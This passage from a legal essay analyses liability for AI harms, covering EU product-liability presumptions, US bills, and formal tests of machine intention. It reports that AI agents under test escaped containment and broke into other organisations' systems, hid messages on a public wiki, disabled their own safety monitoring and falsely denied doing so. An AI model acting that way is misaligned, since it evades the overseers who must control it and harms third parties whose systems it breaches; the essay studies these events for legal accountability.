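| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
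| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Suppose that a Belgian teenager harms himself after using a chatbot released in 2027, and his parents sue. The developer hands over its training records and test results, but the experts can't say which part of the training made the model agree with his most dangerous thoughts. If the parents show that the chatbot was probably defective and that the defect probably caused his injury, the court can presume both and order the developer to pay, even though neither side has explained why the model wrote what it did.

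This last presumption may add little where civil claimants need only show that something is more likely than not, because "likely" is already enough to win. It matters more in countries such as Germany, where judges must ordinarily be convinced that a fact is true. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, by contrast, thought that ordinary causation rules could handle opaque systems.

The developer can rebut any of the presumptions, most obviously by showing how its system behaved and why. The directive therefore gives the party best able to study a system a financial reason to understand it. But a developer that can't explain its own model may lose without anyone having identified a defect, and its engineers wouldn't learn from the judgment what to repair.

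Under the directive, a company also can't defend itself by arguing that a defect arose only after the product's release if the cause was software still within its control, for example because it can send updates. The maker of Matthias's robot dog might therefore have to pay for harm caused by a gait that the robot learned in the apartment. The maker could still escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. Opacity makes it easier for a claimant to obtain a presumption, but it may also support the maker's claim that the defect was undiscoverable.

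### Two proposals for AI in particular

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. It would not help CK, who was refused a phone contract, or a job applicant rejected by biased software. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive, which could have covered such harms and the deployers responsible for them. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, if a claimant proved that a defendant was at fault, presume in some circumstances that the fault led to the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so most such claims still depend on national law.

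US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. American courts have usually treated software as a service, so under the bill families would no longer have to argue that a chatbot is a product, a point Garcia won only partly and provisionally. Developers could still object on free-speech grounds, because a statute can't override the First Amendment.

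## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents: harm without a guilty mind

The families suing OpenAI want courts to judge the design of a chatbot, because no person chose the words it wrote. Criminal law faces a similar difficulty when software does something that would be a crime if a person did it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They did this to do well on the test.

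A person who did the same could go to prison. But the law firm Alston & Bird's advice to companies, *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), notes that no malicious person appears to have started the attack and that nobody seems to have directed it step by step. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not take legal action "at this time" and called for changes to the law. Without a lawsuit or a prosecution, lawyers can only compare the intrusion with existing statutes and cases. They have considered several ways of holding OpenAI liable, but most are hard to apply because nobody there seems to have meant the intrusion to happen.

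### The American law against hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to break into computers and lets victims sue for their losses. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses four offences under the Act, which require different states of mind.

| Offence | State of mind about the act | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information through unauthorised access | Intent | None required |
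| Unauthorised access for fraud | Knowledge | Intent to defraud |
| Sending harmful code | Knowledge | Intent to cause damage |
| Causing damage through unauthorised access | Intent | Recklessness |

Cohen and colleagues think the last offence could apply. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and had left one link to outside software, so a prosecutor could argue that it recklessly disregarded a known risk. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI accessed the computer intentionally, and carelessness in running the test does not prove that.

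Courts have sometimes applied the Act to software that did more harm than its maker intended. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose experimental worm had spread through university, government and military computers. In 2021 a federal court let a claim go forward against Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage. Cohen and colleagues treat both cases as guides to how a court might view an AI agent. But Morris wrote his worm to get into other people's computers and Porsche meant to send its update, even though neither expected the consequences. OpenAI also wanted its models to hack, but only within the test.

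In a more recent civil case involving an AI agent, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI-powered browser logged in to Amazon customers' accounts with their permission and shopped for them. Amazon had expressly told Perplexity to stop. A court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered Perplexity to stop, though the order is on hold during an appeal. Alston & Bird concludes from this that courts may look at what a company knew and did, without asking whether a person directed each visit. That is probably right, but Amazon's case was easier than Hugging Face's would be, because after Amazon's warning Perplexity knew where its software was going and that it was unwelcome there.

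Prosecutors can also rely on wilful blindness, a doctrine under which someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact may count as knowing it. The doctrine fits OpenAI poorly, because a company that tests how well its models can hack is trying to learn what they can do. It would better fit a firm that told a capable agent to find out a competitor's prices and deliberately avoided asking how it did so.

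### Recklessness and the innocent agent

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told the news agency AFP that the company would have to be at least reckless, which he defined as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. Under the Model Penal Code, that would be knowledge rather than recklessness, which is the conscious disregard of a serious risk. OpenAI comes closer to recklessness, because it knew that its models could hack and had tried to confine them.

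Even recklessness is hard to prove against a company that makes a dangerous product. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, describes how Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives had known the fuel tank was dangerous and had not fixed it, to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors did not charge Uber.

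The guide contrasts these cases with that of Marjorie Knoller, whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their San Francisco apartment building. People had repeatedly warned her about the dogs, which had threatened or attacked people and other animals about 30 times, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to control them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter. The California Supreme Court later held that the murder conviction required her to have been aware that she was endangering someone's life. A developer that kept running an agent after 30 break-ins would be in a similar position. But these were homicide cases, and none of the hacking offences in the table covers someone who merely recklessly risks software breaking into a computer.

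An old rule of criminal law holds people responsible for crimes they plan but carry out through someone who is not guilty. If a man persuades a small child to take a stranger's purse, he is guilty of the theft and the child, an "innocent agent", is not. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, applies similar reasoning to a man who orders his dog to attack someone, or who sends a bot to rob a bank knowing what it will do. The rule doesn't apply to OpenAI, because it requires a guilty person acting through an innocent one.

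### If an employee had done it

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. He compares OpenAI with a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer is too rough with people at the door.

LawAI, a research institute, points out that vicarious liability requires a tort, which software cannot commit. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce found the same obstacle in English law.

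Weil's comparison is useful, but it oversimplifies the human case, because employers are not liable for everything their employees do. An employee who hacked another company to cheat on OpenAI's own test would be working against OpenAI, which presumably wanted an honest result. OpenAI could argue that she had acted outside the scope of her job, like a driver who borrows the company van to move a friend's sofa.

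Criminal law raises the same problem. Under a 1909 Supreme Court decision, American companies can be guilty of crimes their employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. Just Security expects courts to have to decide what an AI agent's job was, perhaps from its instructions, and whom it was trying to benefit.

An online proposal, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would avoid the question of scope. Anyone who deployed an AI model would be liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own, so the law would treat OpenAI as having hacked Hugging Face itself. If an offence required intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it, and would need an agreed test for intention in a machine. LawAI warns that treating AI systems' actions as if people had taken them can obscure important differences between AI systems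 and people.

### What OpenAI could have foreseen

The experts AFP interviewed saw more potential in a civil claim for negligence, which does not require intent. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said a court might ask whether the company had been careless or whether this was "just sort of an unavoidable accident". Judges and juries could apply the standard of care for product design, but he noted that no AI agent had broken out of a test and hacked other people before.

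OpenAI's developers reportedly had not expected the agents to get out onto the internet. But as with the Law Commission's robot, a claimant may only have to show that this type of harm was foreseeable. The test environment itself suggests that it was, since developers contain agents because they might get out. A secure environment would also be evidence of care, however. The court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to leave a link to outside software while reducing the models' safeguards, and it could do that without knowing why the agents got out.

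Each new incident makes it harder for a company to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. Calo said that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. LawAI reports that, by late August, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also disclosed serious failures to contain agents. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI later admitted that its agents had used a German wiki as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broken into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

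*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Medicare breach took place in June, before the intrusion at Hugging Face, although the Australian government did not hear of it until September. If OpenAI knew about the breach in early July, it could hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent breaking into another organisation's systems. If it did not know, a claimant could ask whether it should have been watching its agents more closely.

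A negligence claim would also be weak for a reason unrelated to AI. American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, and a company recovering from a break-in may lose little except money and staff time. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does cover the costs of investigation and repair, but only if somebody has violated it. If nobody had the intent that the Act requires, Hugging Face might be unable to recover its losses under either law.

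Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document why they reduce safeguards and who approved the decision. They think a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. Such records would help a court identify people who could be asked to justify the test. But a company could produce the documents without making the test any safer. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* makes this objection to fault-based rules generally, arguing that they encourage bureaucratic processes whose purpose is to make companies blameless.

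### Dangerous activities and dangerous animals

Under strict liability, developers would be liable for harm whether or not they had taken reasonable care. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that ordinary tort law was flexible enough to provide a basis for holding AI companies accountable. He also encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

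American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, sets two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Few companies test models this good at hacking, so OpenAI's test might meet the condition about common use. The condition about physical harm is harder to meet, because an agent that breaks into a software company's servers may injure nobody, although one that shut down a hospital's computers could injure patients.

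Legislators could widen the rule. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, argues for treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous, an older term for much the same thing. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without victims having to prove a defect. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that the model acted on its own, behaved unexpectedly or appeared to have intentions. The bill would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because it covers only catastrophic harm.

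Three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have proposed a framework based on medieval English law about dogs. They classify AI systems by how dangerous the systems are and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Somebody is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
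| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives bad advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: software that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Farrar describes the July intrusion as one version of the wolf scenario. That seems wrong, because a wolf has no owner and these agents had an obvious one. OpenAI trained them, ran them and could have been sued. It lost control of them for a time, but the owner of a pit bull is still responsible for what the dog does after it slips its lead. If such agents counted as wolves, a company could escape responsibility for a system by losing control of it.

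### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has ruled out one such defence. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by Assembly Bill 316 and in effect since January 2026, defendants in civil claims may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which the argument legislators were guarding against had succeeded. As an example of an attempt, it cited the argument that the tribunal in *Moffatt* attributed to Air Canada. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would exclude all evidence about an AI system's part in events, but the bill's final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

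If Hugging Face had sued in California, state law would have barred OpenAI from arguing that it owed nothing because the agents broke in by themselves. But OpenAI could still have used much the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the law, acknowledged that it would not make claimants' cases any easier to prove.

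The ban may affect arguments about causation more. If one person's carelessness gives another an opportunity to do harm, a court may decide that the second person's free and unexpected act breaks the link between the carelessness and the harm. A developer might argue that an agent's unexpected decision does the same. California's law seems to forbid this argument, since it amounts to claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law also allows evidence about causation, so courts will have to decide how much of the argument developers can still make.

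### Two proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Targeted News Service reported that they announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had introduced it. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises its provisions.

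Under the bill, developers could face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. OpenAI knew, because it was testing that ability. A court would therefore only have to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable, and it would not matter that nobody intended the intrusion.

The rule for operators, who put an agent to use, is less clear. In 葉's summary, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Roll Call reports that Hawley had described the plan as making users liable for reckless deployment. Requiring knowledge would protect operators almost as well as the present law does. A rule against reckless deployment would also cover an operator that did not know what its agent would do but knowingly took a serious risk.

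The test for developers is also unusual for a serious crime, because "should have known" describes negligence. Murphy said that executives could go to prison. Criminal law sometimes punishes people for risks they never noticed, but the Model Penal Code requires a gross departure from proper conduct, and a developer's failure to take reasonable precautions could be far less serious than that.

Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

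Trahan's draft would be more useful to a victim like Hugging Face because the victim would not need evidence about how OpenAI had run its test. A verdict under the Hawley–Murphy bill would be harder to obtain but would mean more, because the court would have found that the company had done something wrong, whereas an award under Trahan's draft would decide only who pays.

### Who the government thinks should answer

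The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". AI executives signed an accord at the White House on 29 September that makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", though President Trump called it only "morally binding".

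On 9 October the administration's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and said it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". Prompt reporting matters because a victim cannot sue until it knows whose agent attacked it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI reported on 21 July that the agents were its own.

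These statements all put responsibility on companies, but they don't change what a claimant or prosecutor has to prove. An executive order of June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access" a computer. That describes a person using AI as a tool, and Alston & Bird notes that the order does not extend the hacking statute. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that the present law may hold nobody liable when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. Weil is probably right about criminal liability in a case like this one, but a victim might still win a civil case by proving that the company had been careless.

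### The word "rogue"

Some commentators reject the idea that the agents went rogue. Cohen and colleagues quote a description of the intrusion as "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had decided to switch off safeguards. The word "rogue" is convenient for a company, since it suggests a disloyal servant and draws attention away from whoever set up the test. The machine would then take the blame for decisions that people made, which is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a machine's failure.

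The objection is a good reason to examine OpenAI's decisions, and a court could do so under the law of negligence. Cohen and colleagues go further and think both descriptions support a case under the hacking statute. But hubris is closer to recklessness than to intent, so it would not meet the statute's requirement of intentional access.

Human hubris does not explain what the agents did either. Reduced safeguards made the intrusion possible, but plenty of software runs without safeguards and never breaks into another company. In October 2026 OpenAI described two other cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had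 no satisfying explanation.

If an employee had switched off the monitoring, her manager would want to know whether she had misunderstood an instruction or had something to hide. The answer might decide whether she kept her job. OpenAI has the agent's records and can run the same model again, but it still could not say which case the agent's conduct more closely resembled.

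## Tests for intention in a machine

When an employee switches off a safety monitor, her manager infers her intention from what she does as well as what she says. Several researchers have proposed ways of doing the same for machines. Their tests would let a court describe a system's purpose without deciding whether it has a mind or relying on its own account of its reasons, which may be false. Other scholars think courts should stop asking about a machine's intentions.

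Most of these tests draw on an older idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, people reason from what it is made of, as with a falling stone. From the design stance, they assume that it will work as its maker planned, as with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and expect it to act to serve those goals. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its calculations, but she can predict that it will take her queen if she leaves it undefended, because it is trying to win. Dennett held that a thing has beliefs and goals if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour, and that having them consists of nothing more.

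Many philosophers find this too generous, since it seems to imply that a thermostat has goals. A court could use Dennett's strategy without accepting his conclusion, but it would need evidence from more than one event. A driverless van that scrapes a parked car may have been trying to save time, trying to hit the car, or not trying to do anything involving the car. The court could distinguish these explanations only by how the van would behave in other situations. For example, a van that was only trying to save time would have driven around the car if there had been room.

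### How close a car came to the worst it could do

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a calculation. Its example is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. An analyst first models the scene as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the street, the car's possible actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The car's software is a policy, π, which selects an action in every state. The analyst then chooses the set of states the car may have been aiming for, S_I, here collisions, and a set of policies, Π, that can fairly be compared with the car's.

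From any state *s*, a program can calculate the probability of reaching a collision under the car's own policy, P_π, and under the most and least dangerous policies in Π, P_max and P_min. Two quantities follow:

> σ(s) = P_max(Reach(S_I), s) − P_min(Reach(S_I), s)
>
> ρ_π(s) = [P_π(Reach(S_I), s) − P_min(Reach(S_I), s)] / σ(s)

The scope of agency, σ, measures how much difference the car's choices could make. The intention quotient, ρ, is 0 if the car was as safe as it could have been and 1 if it was as dangerous as it could have been.

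Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing in front of a car. The safest available policy gives a 0.05 probability of a collision, the most dangerous gives 0.85, and the car's own policy gives 0.75. The scope of agency is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, and the intention quotient is (0.75 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.875. In their experiments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues required a scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. They treated a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour, and 0.25 or less as evidence of the opposite. By those standards there is evidence that this car meant to hit the pedestrian, in the sense that it could easily have avoided her and behaved much like a car built to run her over.

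That conclusion depends on which policies the analyst puts in Π. Cano Córdoba and colleagues left out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because it is unfair to compare a car with one that hardly moves. That exclusion is sensible, but similar choices could decide a case.

| Policies in Π | Lowest | Highest | Scope of agency | Intention quotient | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
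| The original set | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.875 | Evidence of intention |
| The same, without policies that slow down before a crossing | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Not enough evidence |
| The original set, plus a policy of chasing the pedestrian | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.74 | Not enough evidence |

The car behaves exactly the same in the last row as in the first, but it no longer meets the standard because someone has thought of a worse car to compare it with. A manufacturer's expert witness would have good reason to propose such a comparison.

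A crash takes several seconds, so the method averages the quotient over the car's states during that time, giving more weight to those where it had more agency. Suppose that a second later the car can change the probability of a collision by only 0.20, and that it brakes weakly, with a quotient of 0.50. The weighted average is (0.80 × 0.875 + 0.20 × 0.50) / (0.80 + 0.20) = 0.80, whereas a simple average would be 0.69, so the late braking counts less in the car's favour.

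Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated street with about 120,000 states. A parked truck hid the pedestrian, the road was slippery, and the car hit her. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, because no policy could have made much difference. The program therefore generated similar scenes in which, for example, the road was drier or the truck was gone. With 21 scenes in all, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope 0.50, which was enough to classify the behaviour as intentional.

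That finding was correct, because the researchers had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, as Cano Córdoba (2025) explains in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that develops the method. They also tested a cautious car, whose quotient was 0.14, and a reckless car that ignored pedestrians. The reckless car's quotient settled at about 0.53, so the method reached no conclusion about it even after 100 scenes. The method sorted three hand-made cars correctly, which is a modest success, but nobody has yet checked whether its results match how people would judge the same crashes.

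The method also needs an accurate model of the street and a description of the software as a policy, which is hard to extract from a neural network. It ignores what the car believes. Cano Córdoba imagines a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 and so accelerates whenever it enters a slow zone. The method would find evidence of intentional speeding, although the car was trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba replies that, for other people on the road, such a car is functionally equivalent to one that speeds on purpose. That may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to ban the car, but it is not enough for a criminal court, which would treat a driver who misread a sign very differently from one who ignored it.

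### Whether the car would have done it anyway

A more serious problem is that the quotient can't distinguish a goal from a side effect. Suppose that a car swerves to avoid five people and hits one, and that no other policy would have been more likely to hit that person. The quotient for hitting her is 1, but few people would say the car was trying to hit her.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes that, roughly, an agent who performs an action intends an outcome if she would not have performed the action had it made no difference to that outcome. In the trolley problem, someone pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one man. She would have pulled the lever even if the man were going to survive, so she did not intend his death.

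To make this precise, they assume that the agent chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility, *u*, and they compare the action, *a*, with a reference set of alternatives, REF(*a*). If the results are certain, the agent intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* when, for some alternative *a′* in the reference set,

> u(*a*) ≤ u(*a′*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have left it)

and no smaller part of *O* meets the same condition. In other words, once those outcomes are guaranteed, the agent has no further reason to prefer *a*.

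In one example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so his death is worth 100 units of utility to Louis, while Sibella's is worth nothing. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would get his 100 units by staying at home, so he intended to kill Rufus. If only Sibella were certain to die, staying at home would gain Louis nothing because Rufus would live. Louis would still plant the bomb, so he did not intend to kill Sibella.

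Now suppose that each death is worth 50 units to Louis. He would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella if Rufus were certain to die anyway, and to kill Rufus if Sibella were. The rough version of the test would therefore imply, absurdly, that he intended neither death. The full definition avoids this by considering the deaths together, since he would have no reason to plant the bomb if both were certain anyway.

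The definition would classify the simulated cars more sharply than the quotient does. A reckless car that ignores pedestrians would have driven the same way if the collision had been impossible, so it did not intend to hit anyone. The car that swerved did not intend to either. This roughly matches criminal law's distinction between purpose and the lesser mental states.

But like the quotient, the definition depends on choices made by whoever applies it. In another version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If the analyst treats being hit and dying as separate events, the person at the lever intended to hit the man but not to kill him, whereas if they count as one event, she intended to kill him. The choice of reference set matters too. Suppose someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend.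 He intended both results if the alternative was having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job at the same pay.

A court would also have to know the agent's utilities. The story gives Louis's, but nobody can directly read those of a trained network, and the goal a developer rewarded in training may not be the one the system learned to pursue. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask a better question about intention than Cano Córdoba does, but answering it takes more information.

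### Rougher tests for courts and regulators

Other proposals don't require a complete model of the system or its surroundings. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts look at three observable features of an AI system. They would use its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to make predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for a standard of care. The court would then map how the system, its developers, its deployers and its users influenced one another, to divide responsibility among the people. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable legal fiction", because a court would treat the machine as an agent only to identify the human decisions behind its behaviour.

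One hypothetical example is CreatorBot, an AI agent whose user asks for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates a team of agents, called ScraperBots, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots. The user asked for nothing unlawful and didn't know about the copying, and the developer can point out that CreatorBot has many lawful uses.

Under this proposal, a court would ask whether the bots pursued copying as a step towards the report, whether they could predict the infringement, and what safeguards they had. A missing safeguard is good evidence against a developer who could have added one. The bots' aims and predictive ability are weaker evidence about the people involved. CreatorBot could plainly set out to copy the material without the user wanting it to or the developer knowing it would. A court would need separate evidence of what the user wanted or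 the developer knew, such as the results of earlier tests.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also want courts to weigh several factors before treating an AI system's conduct as intentional, and to treat it that way only for the purposes of a particular legal rule. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate legal personhood from how the law assigns intent and responsibility, which "can operate without status". They apply their approach to disputes including wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider. A finding of intentional conduct might come closer than a product-defect verdict to what the family believe happened, and the company would still pay.

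Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, would measure a system before it does any harm. Evaluators using their Functional Intentionality Test give it a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- **Purpose (P):** it acts towards a stable objective.
- **Foresight (F):** it anticipates the consequences of its actions.
- **Volition (V):** it starts things that nobody asked it to do.
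- **Temporal commitment (T):** it keeps to a plan over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence (C):** its steps fit together as means to an end.

The overall score is the average:

> FIT score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

A system that scores below 1 is at level 0, and one that scores 3.6 or more is at level 4, the highest. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a system which drafts and revises commercial contracts with little supervision might score 3.0, which is level 3. A lawyer using it should then have to approve important clauses. A developer could lower the score by giving the system less memory or less freedom to act unprompted, which is why they call intentionality a design decision.

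The equal weights are hard to defend if the score is meant to measure intent. A system that scores 4 on everything except foresight, where it scores 0, averages 3.2. That puts it at the same level as the contract drafter, although it can't anticipate any of the harm it does. Chiappetta and Mahari list shortening a system's planning to reduce its foresight as a possible design limit, which would lower the score but might make accidents more likely. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the test, that human scorers may disagree, and that a system might behave differently under evaluation.

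A score that describes a system's general abilities can't show whether a particular act was intentional. Most adult drivers would score very highly, for example, but nearly all of their collisions are accidents.

### What ordinary people think a robot knows

Jurors may have views about a machine's state of mind even if experts do not agree on a test. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, suspected that people blame AI systems for harm because they think such systems can have guilty mental states. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the story, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In half of the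 stories a dry season made many people seriously ill, and in the other half heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

Participants judged the action mainly by whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. If he did, they thought the action wrong, and it made little difference whether he was a person, a company or a robot. They also attributed roughly the same knowledge to all three. Stuart and Kneer wondered whether people meant this literally, so they offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants were no more willing to use these for the robot than for the human. They were much less willing to say that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, but this was true of the human as well.

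When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company. They also blamed the robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm (*p* = 0.047). Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people look for a human to hold responsible when someone has suffered.

The study is weaker evidence about juries than it appears. Its story stated outright that the robot knew, called it "he", and described it as able to make its own decisions. Participants accepted that description, but a jury would have to work out what a robot knew from logs and conflicting experts. The study does suggest that jurors, unlike many philosophers, would not find it absurd to ask what a robot knew. If so, jurors may use their own test for a machine's knowledge when the judge gives them none.

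### Judging people by what was reasonable

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should do without tests for intention in AI systems. They think current systems lack intentions of the human kind, so a rule that requires intent might let anyone who uses one escape liability. They would instead hold the people and companies behind the system to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, so that no one could get away with less care by replacing a person with software. Judges already apply objective standards in many areas. A negligent driver is liable however careful she thought she was being, and a contract means what a reasonable person would have understood by it.

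The most original part of the argument is its explanation of why the law considers intentions. On this view, the best reason for a more demanding subjective standard is to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in a case about online threats to show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening his messages were. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear of prosecution. This reason doesn't apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

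Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a man's crimes and it invents some. A public figure who sues a newspaper for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the newspaper knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for malice in a chatbot. They think a defective product is a better comparison, so a court should ask whether the developer took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model and filtering its output. Ordinary defamation law can deal with a user who deliberately prompts a chatbot to produce defamatory material and publishes it, because that user does have intentions.

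The argument about liberty is incomplete because humans would bear the consequences. A developer worried about defamation claims might block all unflattering statements about politicians, including true ones. Ayres and Balkin answer that the public's interest in receiving information does not protect a newspaper that publishes with actual malice, so it should not protect careless developers either. But the actual-malice rule exists to leave room for honest mistakes, and a standard of reasonable care leaves much less room for them.

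They don't abandon intention completely, either. Where a legal rule requires intention, they want courts to presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This is far simpler than modelling a street with 120,000 states, but it treats far too many results as intended. The existing rule they cite in support applies to someone who knows that a result is certain or substantially certain, and many more results than that are foreseeable. Under their presumption, a court would presume that Matthias's learning lift intended to strand the executive on the 34th floor, because it was foreseeable that the lift would sometimes keep people waiting.

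Supporters of the tests can reply that an objective standard misses the important distinction between intentional and unintentional harm. Cano Córdoba and colleagues think a manufacturer should face stricter accountability if its car harms people intentionally than if the harm comes from negligent design or pure accident. The distinction also has practical value, because a car that intentionally steered towards pedestrians on a wet road will presumably do it again on a dry one, whereas a car that skidded into them may not.

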